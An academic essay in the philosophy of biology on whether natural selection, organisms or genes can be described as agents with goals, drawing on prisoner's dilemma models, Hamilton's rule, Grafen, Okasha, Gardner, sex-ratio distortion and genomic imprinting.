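A simple model shows that natural selection does not aim at higher fitness, even though that would be the natural candidate for its goal. In the model, animals of one species meet in pairs, and each animal either cooperates or defects. Two cooperators have 3 offspring each, and two defectors have 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector has 5 and the cooperator has none. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each animal does better by defecting, whatever the other one does, but two cooperators do better than two defectors.

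Let p be the share of defectors, and suppose that pairs form at random and that offspring behave like their parents. A cooperator meets another cooperator with probability 1 − p, so it has 3(1 − p) offspring on average. A defector has 5(1 − p) + p, which is 5 − 4p. The defector is ahead by 2 − p, which is positive for every possible p, so defection always spreads. Average fitness in the whole population is

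(1 − p) × 3(1 − p) + p × (5 − 4p) = 3 − p − p².

| Share of defectors | Offspring per cooperator | Offspring per defector | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost 0 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 25% | 2.25 | 4 | 2.69 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 3 | 2.25 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 2 | 1.69 |
| Almost 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Selection favours the defectors in every generation, and the population's average number of offspring falls from 3 to 1. Similarly, the trees in a forest would all need less wood if they stayed short, but then any tree that grew taller would take the light.

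The same payoffs can produce the opposite result. Suppose each animal meets its own type with probability r and otherwise meets a random partner, as might happen if relatives live close together. If r is more than one half, cooperators have more offspring than defectors at every value of p, and selection raises average fitness from 1 to 3. So whether selection increases average fitness depends on facts about the population, such as who meets whom.

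In a 2009 book, Godfrey-Smith called agential thinking "something of a trap". Veit (2021), in *Agential thinking*, reports that Dennett complained in a review that the book gave no examples of people whom such thinking had misled. The prisoner's dilemma at least shows how it could mislead someone. A person who imagined Mother Nature choosing what is best for the species would wrongly expect cooperation to spread under random pairing.

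A defender of the Mother Nature description could say that she aims at relative fitness, meaning that she favours whichever variant leaves more offspring than its rivals. This holds in every row of the table, but it only restates what natural selection is. An equally short description makes the same predictions without mentioning a goal, as with the lightning that "wants" to reach the ground.

The biologist R. A. Fisher connected selection with rising fitness in a more sophisticated way. His "fundamental theorem of natural selection", from 1930, equates the change in average fitness that selection directly causes with a measure of heritable variation, which can't be negative. On this view, average fitness falls only if the environment gets worse. In the model above, suppose half the animals defect and their share then rises by one percentage point. If everyone's prospects stayed the same,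 average fitness would rise by 0.015, because animals with 3 offspring would replace animals with 1.5. But everyone now meets more defectors, which lowers the average by about 0.035, so overall it falls by about 0.02.

Okasha objects in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* that the direct effects of selection are hard to separate from the indirect ones. The model supports this objection. The environment got worse because selection spread the defectors, so it seems arbitrary to attribute the gain to selection but not the loss.

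Okasha has other reasons for distrusting type 2 thinking. Sometimes the fittest genotype can't become universal. People with one copy of the sickle-cell gene have some protection against malaria, while people with two copies get sickle-cell disease. When two carriers have children, on average only half of the children have exactly one copy. He also doubts the analogy with rational choice. A rational chooser ranks the options and takes the best, but the ranking of traits by fitness can change with the environment, or with how common each trait has become. As Wilson reports, Okasha concludes that no theory guarantees that selection maximises fitness, so we need evidence to tell whether organisms are well adapted.

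### Which of two traits selection favoured

Selection might have no overall goal and still favour particular traits for particular reasons. Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini attacked this idea too, in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010). Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise. Suppose that in some early population, every animal with a heart did both, the other animals did neither, and the animals with hearts reproduced more. Both traits would spread. Biologists would say that there was selection for pumping blood, and that the noise merely came with it. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini denied that any fact makes this true.

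The philosopher Elliott Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, reconstructs Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini's argument. If there was selection for the heart's pumping but not for its thumping, then pumping would have spread even without the noise, and the noise would not have spread without the pumping. They thought these counterfactuals could be true only if selection is an agent with intentions or there are laws about which traits selection favours. But selection has no mind, and they argued that there are no such laws.

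Fodor, in *Against Darwinism*, had already used an example to explain what difference an agent would make. Granny breeds zinnias to sell at the market. The zinnias that fetch the best prices also have elaborate roots, so when she chooses for price she also gets the roots. Yet she is selecting for price, because that is what she has in mind. If the plants with short roots sold better, she would choose those. Natural selection has nothing in mind because, as Fodor wrote, "Mother Nature is a fiction, and fictions can't select things."

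Critics replied that causes can determine which trait is selected for, as Granny's intentions do. Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, says that there is selection for a trait if having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better. His example is a toy that sorts marbles by letting them fall through round holes. In one batch, the round marbles are the only red ones, and all of them are red. Only red marbles fall through, but the toy sorts for shape, so a round green marble would have fallen through too. Fodor agreed, and said that the structure of the toy makes the counterfactual true. Sober asked why mechanisms in nature couldn't do the same.

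Godfrey-Smith imagines animals whose outer colour always goes together with the colour of an internal part. Predators eat more of the animals with one outer colour because that colour is easier to see. The colour of the internal part has nothing to do with these deaths. If many deaths happen this way, there is selection against the conspicuous outer colour. Godfrey-Smith adds that we can identify the cause without first knowing the counterfactuals. We find out what each trait does in the animals' lives, and the counterfactuals summarise what we have learned.

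Scientists can also test such claims by experiment. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini accepted that someone who wonders whether the whisky or the ice is making him drunk can try each separately. As Sober notes, geneticists do much the same with two genes that always occur together. They disable one, then the other, then both, and compare how well the organisms survive and reproduce.

When the philosophers Ned Block and Philip Kitcher raised a similar objection, Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini replied that they had never denied that one of two linked traits might cause animals to reproduce more, only that natural selection could distinguish that trait from the other. Godfrey-Smith answers that there is nothing further for selection to distinguish, because selection consists of animals living, reproducing and dying from particular causes. Asking how it could "see" those causes treats it as an agent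 again. This answer seems decisive, because Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini rejected the idea of Mother Nature but then faulted selection for being unable to do what only such an agent could.

Their claim that there are no laws is also doubtful. Fodor is right that being big isn't in general better for fitness than being small. But Sober points out that a law can specify the circumstances in which it applies, and he gives Fisher's theory of the sex ratio as an example. Suppose animals mate at random, and sons and daughters cost the same to rear. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so if males outnumber females, the average female will have more offspring than the average male. There will then be selection for producing daughters. This is true of any population that meets the conditions, including ones that never existed. (It also illustrates Okasha's point about unstable rankings,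 since daughters lose their advantage as they become more common.)

Fodor's example of frogs is harder to deal with. Frogs snap at flies, and where they live most of the small black dots in the air are flies, so it is unclear whether there was selection for snapping at flies or for snapping at black dots. An experimenter could release inedible black pellets and show that frogs benefit from swallowing flies but not pellets, which would show that the dots mattered only because they were usually flies. But the flies mattered only because they were food, and the same snap would have spread if the dots had been edible beetles. "Catching flies" and "catching food" describe the same causal history. Causal facts can distinguish the heart's pumping from its thumping, but they don't always determine a single description of what a trait is for.

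### What Mother Nature would have to believe

Taking the intentional stance towards selection requires attributing beliefs to it as well as desires, but von Bülow argues that the beliefs add nothing to the explanation. He first sets aside the idea of one agent behind all of evolution, because selection makes predators better at catching prey and prey better at escaping, and it would be hard to find a sensible goal that explains both. He therefore looks at a single population, for which Mother Nature might "want" the animals to reproduce as well as possible and "believe" that good eyesight will help them. For a population in a dark cave, she might "believe" that eyes waste resources.

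Beliefs are useful in explanations partly because they can be false. A driver may fail to stop because he mistook the clutch for the brake. Mother Nature could make a comparable mistake only by accident, for example if lightning killed the few animals with the best eyesight. If good eyesight failed to spread in a large population over many generations, accidents like this would be so unlikely to explain it that biologists would look for a hidden disadvantage instead. Mother Nature's settled "beliefs" would therefore always match the facts, so the facts are enough to explain the result. Good eyesight spread because it helped the animals to reproduce, and saying that she thought it would adds nothing to the explanation.

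Von Bülow may underestimate how often chance matters in small populations, where a harmful variant can occasionally spread to every member. Even then, chance explains the outcome better than a mistake by natural selection does.

He thinks the design stance doesn't suit selection either. Someone who digs up the head of a hammer can work out the shape of the missing handle, because the two parts had to fit together. Nobody designed natural selection, and we can't infer one part of the process from another in this way. If saying that selection's function is to produce adaptations only means that it does produce them, then everything has the function of doing whatever it regularly does.

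He proposes a simpler "selection stance". Someone who adopts it identifies a quality that a process selects for and assumes that the process will increase that quality in the long run, along with whatever contributes to it. In evolution, the quality is being better at reproducing than other members of the population. The stance doesn't require an agent that believes or chooses anything. He suggests that it also suits other processes, including learning by reward. It can handle the prisoner's dilemma as long as the quality is relative, because defectors always outreproduce cooperators, even while average reproduction falls.

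We can't use the selection stance to work out which traits will help an animal reproduce. For that, von Bülow says, we still have to take the design stance or the intentional stance towards the organisms themselves. For example, feigning a broken wing works because the predator wants a meal and can be fooled, so the beliefs and desires in this explanation are the predator's. Von Bülow calls his arguments persuasive rather than compelling, and isn't sure whether he has described a stance in Dennett's sense or an abstract theory of selection.

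### What a realist can keep

Von Bülow suspects that Dennett kept the idea of Mother Nature because he wanted the rationales to be real and thought this required someone to appreciate them. (Dennett also thought that human purposes derive from selection.) But by Dennett's own test, a pattern can be real even if nobody ever notices it, and the same should apply to the reason the broken-wing display evolved.

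A realist can therefore accept that free-floating rationales are real without accepting that Mother Nature is real. The rationale for the display consists of facts about birds and predators: the display drew predators away, more chicks survived as a result, and birds have the display today because of this. Any of these claims could be false. If they are true, a realist can say that selection designed the display to deceive predators and mean only that this history occurred, which does not give selection a goal of its own.

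An instrumentalist can still imagine Mother Nature as a designer to guess quickly what a trait is for. The guess will often be right, because selection tends to spread traits that help their bearers reproduce. It is least reliable when what helps each animal harms the others, and then we have to work out which animals leave more offspring and why.

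## Organisms as agents that pursue fitness

A biologist who stops attributing goals to natural selection can still attribute them to the organisms it produced, saying for example that a swallow wants to escape the cold or that a worker bee wants the queen's offspring reared. But selection favoured the behaviour in each case for its effects, so the biologist could simply call those effects functions. If the goal is only the function under another name, "wants" adds nothing to the explanation, just as it added nothing in the lightning example.

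Okasha thinks it does add something, because functions belong to traits whereas wants belong to the whole organism. He compares this to the distinction in psychology between part of a person's brain, which processes what the eyes take in, and the person, who sees a car coming and steps out of the way. Describing what a person wants assumes that their goals don't clash too badly and that their actions mostly further those goals, whereas a scientist can describe the brain part by part without assuming this. Okasha argues that if someone is divided enough, we can't say what they believe or are trying to do.

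For organisms, the corresponding assumption is unity of purpose, which requires that an organism's traits evolved because they contribute to one overall goal. Okasha takes this goal to be fitness, or perhaps inclusive fitness. Finding food, keeping warm and mating are then steps towards it. Listing the functions of an organism's traits doesn't require this assumption, because every function listed could be correct even if the traits worked against each other.

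The assumption is useful for studying trade-offs. A bird's feathers keep it warm and its dance attracts mates, but a biologist can't tell from these two functions how much energy the bird should spend on each when food is short. Assuming an overall goal of leaving offspring lets the biologist compare warmth and mating in the same unit. Okasha quotes the biologist Derek Roff, who wrote that the first "decision" an organism must make is when to start reproducing. An animal that breeds early has less time to grow, and a bigger animal may rear more young. A biologist can work out the best age to start breeding by asking what an agent that wanted as many offspring as possible would do, and then check the answer against real animals.

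An organism has unity of purpose only if the genes behind its different traits benefit from the same outcomes, which is a question of fact. These genes usually do, because organisms have evolved ways to suppress conflict among their parts. For example, the two copies of a gene in an animal's body normally have an equal chance of getting into each egg or sperm, so neither can gain at the other's expense. Some genes distort inheritance in their own favour, but Okasha thinks most organisms are close enough to full unity for us to treat them as agents. He says this unity is a real pattern that we would miss if we talked only about functions.

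### An ant on a blade of grass

The liver fluke *Dicrocoelium dendriticum* is a parasitic flatworm that spends part of its life in an ant and has to get into a sheep to complete its life cycle. Every evening, an infected ant climbs a blade of grass and clamps its jaws onto the tip, which makes a sheep more likely to swallow it. Most of the ant's other behaviour, such as foraging, still helps it survive. Okasha describes the ant as if it were pursuing two incompatible goals at once. A biologist who treated the ant as a single agent would look for a way that it benefits from the climb and wouldn't find one.

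One could object that the climb isn't one of the ant's own evolved traits, because it evolved through its benefit to flukes. On this view the climb is more like an injury, and the ant still has one purpose, which the parasite frustrates. But a biologist can then use that purpose to predict only what the ant would do without the fluke. To predict the climb, the biologist needs a second agent with its own goal.

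Wilson objects more generally that probably no organism would have unity of purpose if a single trait that evolved for some other reason were enough to destroy it. But if the condition allows some disunity, as our ordinary idea of human agency does, it is unclear when a biologist should stop treating the organism as an agent. Wilson adds that a richer psychological vocabulary could cover the awkward cases. Some plants carry genes that make them male-sterile, and one could say that the plant has decided to put up with this, just as one could say that the ant puts up with its fluke.

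Wilson is right that unity comes in degrees, but Dennett's test allows for this. An infected ant is like a frame with some dots the wrong colour, and the goal of survival still gives a short description of most of what it does. Saying that the ant "puts up with" the fluke doesn't shorten the description, because one could say the same of any harmful trait after discovering it. A biologist has reason to posit a second agent when doing so gives a shorter description than a growing list of exceptions.

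### What organisms would have to maximise

Survival can't be the overall goal. Males of *Antechinus*, a group of small marsupials, mate so frantically during the breeding season that their livers fail, their guts bleed, and they die soon afterwards. Males that experimenters kept away from females lived longer. An agent might mate like this if it wanted offspring, but not if it wanted to live. Having as many of its own offspring as possible can't be an animal's overall goal either, because honeybee workers leave most of the reproduction to the queen.

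The biologist William Hamilton proposed a solution in 1964. His rule is that selection favours helping a relative when

r × b > c,

where c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number of extra offspring the relative has as a result, and r is their relatedness, roughly the chance that they share a given gene through common descent. For full sisters in most animals, r is one half.

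A rare gene that makes its bearers help their sisters illustrates the reasoning. Each offspring the helper gives up would have had a one in two chance of inheriting the gene. The sister has a one in two chance of carrying it, so each of her extra offspring has a one in four chance. If the helper gives up c offspring and the sister has b more as a result, the gene gains copies when b/4 > c/2, or b/2 > c. If the helper gives up one offspring, the sister must therefore have more than two extra for the gene to gain copies. A cousin, with a relatedness of one eighth, would have to have more than eight.

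Honeybee males hatch from unfertilised eggs, which affects how closely workers are related to them. A queen mates with many males, so most of her workers are half-sisters. A worker's relatedness is 1/4 to the queen's sons but only 1/8 to a half-sister's sons. If she eats a half-sister's egg and the colony rears one of the queen's sons in its place, she loses 1/8 and gains 1/4. If the queen had mated only once, the workers would be full sisters, related by 3/8 to each other's sons, and the same exchange would lose 3/8 to gain 1/4. So whether "the workers want the queen's offspring reared" fits a species should depend partly on how often its queens mate.

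Inclusive fitness is Hamilton's measure of an animal's success. It counts the animal's own offspring, except any owed to help from others, plus the extra offspring that the animal's behaviour gives its relatives, weighted by relatedness. Because inclusive fitness counts only what the animal itself brings about, it is a natural candidate for an agent's goal.

The biologist Alan Grafen tried to formalise this idea mathematically. *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* (Bourrat and Barron, 2026) says his formal Darwinism project represents natural selection as if organisms were solving optimisation problems to maximise their inclusive fitness. Grafen proved links between a description of how gene frequencies change over generations and a description of an agent with a set of options and a quantity to maximise. If some organisms do better than others, a gene becomes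 more common to the extent that its carriers do better. If every organism already does as well as it possibly could, selection changes no gene frequencies and would favour no possible variant. The converse also holds.

The main objection is that these links don't show that populations ever reach the optimum. Where malaria is common, the sickle-cell gene can settle at a frequency that selection no longer changes, even though many people still don't have the fittest genotype. Grafen could reply that a variant that protected against malaria without causing sickle-cell disease would spread if it arose, so his condition for an optimum isn't met. This is correct, but then his result doesn't show that the people in this population are maximisers. Okasha discusses Grafen's project at length in his book but still concludes that only evidence can show how well adapted organisms are.

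The biologist Andy Gardner thinks this misses the point. In *The agent concept is a scientific tool* (2019), a review of the book, he argues that results of this kind matter because they identify the agent and its goal, even though they don't predict perfect adaptation. He thinks Fisher's fundamental theorem identifies the agent as the individual organism and its goal as fitness. A modified version, for populations in which relatives interact, makes the goal inclusive fitness. Veit reports Okasha's reply that Gardner is reading his own agenda into Fisher. The reply seems fair, since the theorem doesn't mention agents. It can show which quantity selection pushes upwards, other things being equal, but calling that quantity the organism's goal also requires the organism's traits to work together.

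### Where selection and rational choice part

In a 1998 essay, Sober examined a common rule of thumb that he called the heuristic of personification. According to this heuristic, the trait that will evolve is the one a rational agent would choose if it wanted to maximise its fitness. This works well for traits such as thick fur in a cold climate, but Sober argued that it can fail in the prisoner's dilemma.

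With random pairing, a rational agent would defect and defection also spread, so there was no conflict. Now suppose again that each animal meets its own type with probability r and otherwise meets a random partner. Two cooperators still have 3 offspring each and two defectors have 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector has 5 and the cooperator has 0.

In a population almost entirely of defectors, the typical animal meets another defector and has 1 offspring. A rare cooperator meets another cooperator with probability r and has 3r offspring on average, so cooperators spread if r is greater than 1/3. In a population almost entirely of cooperators, the typical animal has 3 offspring. A rare defector meets another defector with probability r and a cooperator otherwise, so it has r + 5(1 − r) = 5 − 4r offspring on average. Rare defectors therefore do not spread if r is greater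 than 1/2.

| r | Offspring of a rare cooperator (defectors have 1) | Offspring of a rare defector (cooperators have 3) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | All defect |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 4.2 | All defect |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.4 | One third cooperate |
| 0.6 | 1.8 | 2.6 | All cooperate |

When r is between 1/3 and 1/2, each type spreads when it is rare, so the population settles at a mixture of the two. At r = 0.4, two thirds of the animals defect at equilibrium, and both types average 1.8 offspring.

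Defection is still dominant (better whatever the partner does), and many theorists hold that a rational agent always takes a dominant option. At r = 0.6, such an agent would defect, but selection would make every animal in the population cooperate.

The agent's choice can differ from what selection favours because the two depend on different comparisons. The agent takes its partner as given and considers what would happen if it acted differently. Selection favours whichever type leaves more offspring on average, and cooperators have better partners on average. A cooperator that switched to defection would keep its good partner and do even better, but the animals in the model can't switch.

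### Changing the agent to fit the result

Sober concluded only that the rule of thumb fails if rational agents should always take a dominant option, and not everyone accepts that they should. In the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's theory of rational choice, an agent evaluates each option by supposing that it has chosen it. If it cooperates, it is probably the cooperating type, so its partner probably cooperates too. The average it calculates for each option is then the average number of offspring for that type, so its choice always agrees with selection. Critics of Jeffrey's theory object that the agent treats cooperating as a way to get a better partner, when it is only evidence of having one.

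The other way to keep treating the organism as an agent is to give it a different goal. Inclusive fitness seems the obvious candidate, since relatives tend to be of the same type and r can stand for their relatedness. But if the agent counts its own offspring plus r times its partner's, it cooperates at the wrong values of r. With a partner who cooperates, it gets 3 + 3r by cooperating and 5 by defecting, so it cooperates only if r is greater than 2/3. With a partner who defects, it gets 5r by cooperating and 1 + r by defecting, so it cooperates only if r is greater than 1/4. The correct thresholds were 1/2 and 1/3, so at r = 0.6 the model wrongly predicts defection in a population of cooperators.

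Hamilton's rule goes wrong here because the benefit b and cost c of helping depend on the partner. A cooperator loses 2 offspring and gives its partner 3 if the partner also cooperates, but loses 1 and gives 4 if the partner defects. Biologists can restore the rule by treating b and c as statistical averages over the whole population. For rare cooperators at r = 1/3, b is 3.75 and c is 1.25, so rb exactly equals c. But these averages change with r and with the number of cooperators, and biologists have to know how many offspring each type has before calculating them.

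A different goal gives the right answer every time. The agent maximizes a weighted average of the number of offspring it would have with its actual partner (weight 1 − r) and the number it would have if its partner behaved as it does (weight r). When r = 0.6 and the partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6, as in the table.

This agent behaves just like Jeffrey's, which wants only its own offspring and takes its choice as evidence about its partner. This agent instead believes that its partner is a random member of the population, but wants something more complicated. The two would behave differently only if they could recognise a partner's type and respond to it, which the animals in the model can't do. This is the circle between beliefs and desires that Dennett noticed in 1971. If the animal has no beliefs, nothing inside it could make one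 description truer than the other. A realist can say that cooperation spread because cooperators tended to meet each other, but has no grounds for saying which of the two goals the animals have.

These repairs can also make the attribution empty. If a biologist first calculates which type leaves more offspring and then chooses beliefs and desires to match, the attribution can't be wrong and predicts nothing new. Mother Nature's supposed aim of relative fitness had the same defect. The honeybee case is different because the biologist can estimate relatedness from the queen's matings and then make a prediction, which could be wrong, about which eggs workers will eat. Attributing the goal is more useful still if it also predicts how workers feed the brood and defend the hive. No single game can show that an organism has an overall goal in this sense, because that claim is about how its traits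 fit together.

### A tool for making predictions

Gardner is more interested in what biologists can do with the idea that organisms are agents than in whether it is true. He argues that scientific concepts are justified by their usefulness. He regards the agent as a useful fiction, like the fractions of a rabbit that biologists allow when they model cycles in rabbit numbers, or the perfectly straight lines and infinitely distant light sources in other models.

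The organism's goal serves to define an optimum, since a bird can have a best time to start breeding only if that time is best for something. Gardner stresses that a trait can have an optimum without reaching it, and says that no real trait ever does. Biologists mostly want to explain variation, such as why one species breeds earlier than another. The prediction that workers will eat each other's eggs more readily where queens mate with more males doesn't require any colony to be at its optimum.

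Gardner also claims that people solve problems much more easily when they think in terms of agents and goals. He gives no evidence for this, though it is plausible. Veit objects that scientists' use of a concept doesn't prove that it is useful, and that Gardner assumes what he ought to show. A projectivist could add that if such thinking comes easily to us, we will also do it where it doesn't help.

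Gardner is close to instrumentalism about which entity to treat as the agent. When a white blood cell engulfs a bacterium, a biologist can treat the cell as an agent maximising its inclusive fitness, or treat its behaviour as part of the whole body's response to an infection. The body's cells are clones, so what is best for the cell is best for the body. Gardner regards both descriptions as equally valid because they make the same predictions. A realist could also accept both, but on the grounds that the two attributions don't conflict if the cell and the body really do benefit from the same outcomes.

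In *Biological agency*, a 2025 paper in the *Journal of Evolutionary Biology*, DiFrisco and Gawne find no empirical evidence that an "agency perspective" can advance experimental research. This does not contradict Gardner, because they are writing about agency in a different sense. Gardner's agent is a device for working out what selection would favour. DiFrisco and Gawne are criticising the idea that all organisms, with or without a nervous system, have a capacity for goal-directed and self-determining activity that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. They accept that some biologists use "agent" as a metaphor for whatever selection acts on, and reply that biology has hardly neglected agency in that sense.

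One of their examples is wound healing. Suppose someone explains it by saying that the organism has the goal of healing. An experimenter can't add or remove this goal to see what difference it makes, and the goal doesn't explain why some wounds fail to heal. Biologists make progress by tracing the signals that control inflammation and the growth of new cells.

DiFrisco and Gawne also reject the proposal that a goal is any state that a system reliably reaches despite disturbances. Animals reliably die, from many different starting points, but nobody thinks death is their goal. DiFrisco and Gawne argue that biologists have to appeal to natural selection or, in a few animals, to mental representations to say which end states count as goals.

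These arguments are strong against anyone who treats the goal as an extra cause inside the organism. They don't affect Gardner's agent, which isn't meant to cause anything. Some disagreement remains, because DiFrisco and Gawne also think that talk of goals hasn't produced the kind of progress that concepts such as fitness and adaptation have. The honeybee prediction doesn't settle this. It follows from Hamilton's rule without any mention of an agent, but thinking about what a worker would want may help a biologist come up with it. Measuring how much it helps would require comparing how well biologists do with and without thinking this way.

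Bourrat and Barron take a middle position by separating whether something is a candidate for having goals from whether it is useful to explain it in terms of goals. By their test, something is a candidate if it could keep itself going and reproduce for a while after being moved to a random place in its normal environment. Most organisms pass. A heart doesn't, because it has to be connected to the rest of the body in a particular way, although "the heart is for pumping blood" is still a useful explanation. A honeybee hive passes, since it keeps going when beekeepers move it. A single worker presumably wouldn't pass, since she can't found a colony alone, so by this test she is a poorer candidate than the hive.

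Bourrat and Barron think that goal-based explanations are useful because they are short and suggest hypotheses, but that they can also mislead. Biologists once believed that a worker bee's role was to serve the queen and raise her offspring, which hid how much workers collectively control the queen. Saying that the workers want the queen's offspring reared could encourage the same mistake. Inclusive fitness gives a more accurate goal. A worker's relatedness to the queen's sons is 1/4, but to her own sons it is 1/2, so the goal that explains why workers eat each other's eggs also explains why some of them lay eggs.

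## Genes as agents with interests

Relatedness matters in Hamilton's rule only because it measures how likely a relative is to carry a copy of the same gene. So a biologist can leave the animal out and ask what would produce the most copies of the gene. Richard Dawkins did this in *The Selfish Gene* (1976), where he treated genes as the agents and animals as machines that carry them. Wilson (2005), in *Genes and the Agents of Life*, quotes Dawkins's remark that a monkey is "a machine that preserves genes up trees".

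A gene, in Dawkins's sense, is a stretch of DNA short enough to pass intact through many generations. (Longer stretches break up because an animal's paired chromosomes swap pieces when it makes eggs or sperm.) Dawkins calls a gene selfish if its effects improve its own chances of survival at the expense of its rivals. He meant this as a statement about effects, not motives. A gene survives as a series of copies, which can last for a million years even though each molecule soon perishes.

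A gene's rivals are its other alleles, the versions that could occupy the same place on the chromosome. Suppose a thousand animals carry two thousand copies of a gene, and 200 of these, or 10%, are an allele for helping sisters. The sentence "a gene for helping sisters looks after its own interests, because sisters carry copies of it" then means that this share will rise, because the allele gains more copies through the sisters than it loses through the helpers. This could be false, for instance if the allele loses more copies than it gains. *The intellectual vacuity of attributing “agency” and “purpose” to organisms* (2024), a post on the biology blog Why Evolution Is True, describes evolution in general this way, as sorting genetic variation by "whether genes leave more or fewer copies".

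For most genes, attributing an interest to the gene predicts the same thing as attributing one to the animal. A gene for thick fur spreads in a cold climate because warm animals have more offspring, so one could equally well say that the animal wants to keep warm. Attributing interests to genes is useful only if it predicts something that the animal's interests don't.

### An X chromosome that destroys sperm

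Normally, half of a male fruit fly's sperm carry his X chromosome and produce daughters, and half carry his Y and produce sons. In *Drosophila pseudoobscura* and several related species, some males have a version of the X that destroys the sperm carrying the Y, so they father almost only daughters. If these males still fertilise as many eggs as other males, their X gets into nearly all of their offspring instead of half.

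A father's own interest would often be the opposite of his X chromosome's. According to Fisher's theory of the sex ratio, a fly that wanted grandchildren would want sons whenever males were scarce. But a father never passes his X to a son, so the X gains nothing from a son's success. Asking what the fly wants would lead us to predict more sons, yet these males have more daughters, as we would predict by asking what the X has to gain.

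Biologists can also use the gene's interest to predict which other genes will resist it. Genes on the Y chromosome aren't passed on when the sperm carrying them die, and genes on the autosomes leave more copies through sons than through daughters when males are scarce. In *Drosophila simulans*, biologists have found suppressors on both the Y and the autosomes.

A simpler case shows how far a harmful allele can spread. Suppose an allele enters a share k of a carrier's gametes (eggs or sperm) in both sexes, where a fair share is one half. Inheriting two copies kills the embryo, but one copy does no harm.

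Let x be the share of adults that carry the allele. They all have one copy, so the allele's share of all gametes is q = kx. If the adults mate at random, a share q² of embryos inherit two copies and die, and a share 2q(1 − q) inherit one. Carriers therefore make up the following share of the next generation's adults:

2q(1 − q) / (1 − q²) = 2q / (1 + q).

The population settles when this equals x. Putting kx in place of q gives x = 2kx / (1 + kx), so 1 + kx = 2k, and

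x = (2k − 1) / k.

The allele's share of gametes is then 2k − 1, and the share of embryos that die is the square of that.

| Share of a carrier's gametes (k) | Carriers among adults | Embryos that die |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 33% | 4% |
| 0.75 | 67% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 89% | 64% |

With k = 0.6, one adult in three carries the allele, and 4% of embryos die in every generation. Only carriers lose offspring, and they lose 12% of them. The allele's frequency still stays constant. Out of every 100 gametes from a carrier, 60 have the allele, and 12 of those end up in embryos that die, which leaves 48. An allele passed on at the normal rate would be in 50 of the 100, and at the population's average death rate of 4% it would also be left with 48.

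No animal in this population gains anything from the allele, just as the infected ant gains nothing from climbing the grass.

House mice have something similar called the t haplotype, a large block of genes on one chromosome. Males with one copy pass it to 90% or more of their offspring, while females with one copy pass it to about half. Many versions kill embryos that inherit two copies. The same reasoning, with the bias in males only, predicts that about two thirds of adult mice will be carriers. Surveys of wild mice usually find far fewer, so something else must keep the block less common. Its "interest" correctly predicts the direction of the bias but is a poor guide to how common the block will be.

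### Two sets of genes in one fetus

An animal's cells use both copies of most genes, one from each parent. For some genes, they use only the father's copy or only the mother's, which biologists call genomic imprinting. Imprinting is puzzling if the animal is the agent, because the animal gives up the protection of a spare copy. The biologist David Haig explained imprinting as the result of a conflict of interests between the two copies.

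Suppose a mouse fetus could take extra food from its mother, raising its own expected reproduction by b and lowering that of her later offspring by c in total. A gene that the fetus got from its mother has a one in two chance of being in each of those later offspring, so it gains copies only if b is greater than c/2. If the later offspring have a different father, a gene from this fetus's father won't be in them (except by coincidence), so it gains copies whenever b is greater than zero. The fetus as a whole is related to these half-siblings by 1/4, so taking the food increases its inclusive fitness if b is greater than c/4.

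Under inclusive fitness, the fetus has a single best level of demand, while Haig's explanation predicts that genes from the father and genes from the mother will push demand in opposite directions. Mouse fetuses use only the father's copy of Igf2, a gene that makes a growth factor, and only the mother's copy of Igf2r, a gene whose product removes that growth factor. Mice that inherit a broken Igf2 from their father weigh about 60% of normal at birth, but a broken copy from their mother does not affect their weight. Mice that inherit a broken Igf2r from their mother grow too large.

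If fathers' genes promote more fetal growth in species where females mate with many males, crosses between species with different mating systems should upset the balance between maternal and paternal genes. This happens in deer mice, where a father from a promiscuous species and a mother from a mostly monogamous one have oversized young, and the reverse cross produces undersized ones. Biologists have proposed other explanations for some imprinted genes, and not all of these genes affect growth. For the ones that do, Haig's account explains both the existence and the direction of the effect. A single interest of the fetus could not explain this, because its maternal and paternal genes have conflicting interests in its growth.

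### Dawkins's Necker cube

Dawkins opened *The Extended Phenotype* (1982) with the Necker cube, a line drawing of a transparent cube that seems to switch between two orientations as you look at it. The lines fit both equally well, and neither is the correct one. Dawkins compared this switch to looking at evolution from the gene's point of view, and said that no experiment could prove that view right or wrong. He later thought the comparison was too cautious, because a new way of seeing familiar facts can lead people to discover other facts.

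Some biologists have concluded that there is nothing to argue about. Wilson quotes the entomologists Andrew Bourke and Nigel Franks, who hold that selection on colonies, groups, individuals and kin are "all aspects of gene selection". On this view, people who argue about which kind of selection is really at work mostly agree without realising it.

For thick fur, the gene-level and organism-level descriptions express the same pattern, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit express the same temperature. Anyone who knows how many offspring each kind of animal has, and that a parent's two alleles are equally likely to be passed on, can calculate how each allele's frequency will change.

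The fruit fly is different, because the two points of view predict opposite sex ratios. Dawkins's Necker cube claim still holds for full descriptions of what happens, since a complete account of which sperm die and which chromosomes get through could be written about flies or about genes. But it does not always hold for the goals that people use to shorten those descriptions. "The fly wants grandchildren" has a large exception, which "the X gets itself into as many offspring as it can" covers. Where inheritance is unfair, then, the two goals pick out two real patterns.

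### Does selection act on genes or only change their numbers?

Sober and Lewontin argued in *Artifact, Cause and Genic Selection* (1982) that one can always calculate an average fitness for an allele, but that the average is often only bookkeeping. Their example was the sickle-cell allele. Suppose, for illustration, that malaria leaves people without the allele with 10% fewer surviving children than people with one copy, and that people with two copies have no children. The allele then settles at one eleventh of all copies of the gene.

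At equilibrium, the sickle-cell allele and the ordinary one do equally well on average, so the gene-level accounts show no difference between them. But people still die of malaria and sickle-cell disease in every generation. The sickle-cell allele also has no constant effect on survival, since it protects people with one copy and harms people with two. For Sober and Lewontin, selection here acts on people with different pairs of alleles, and the alleles' average fitnesses result from that.

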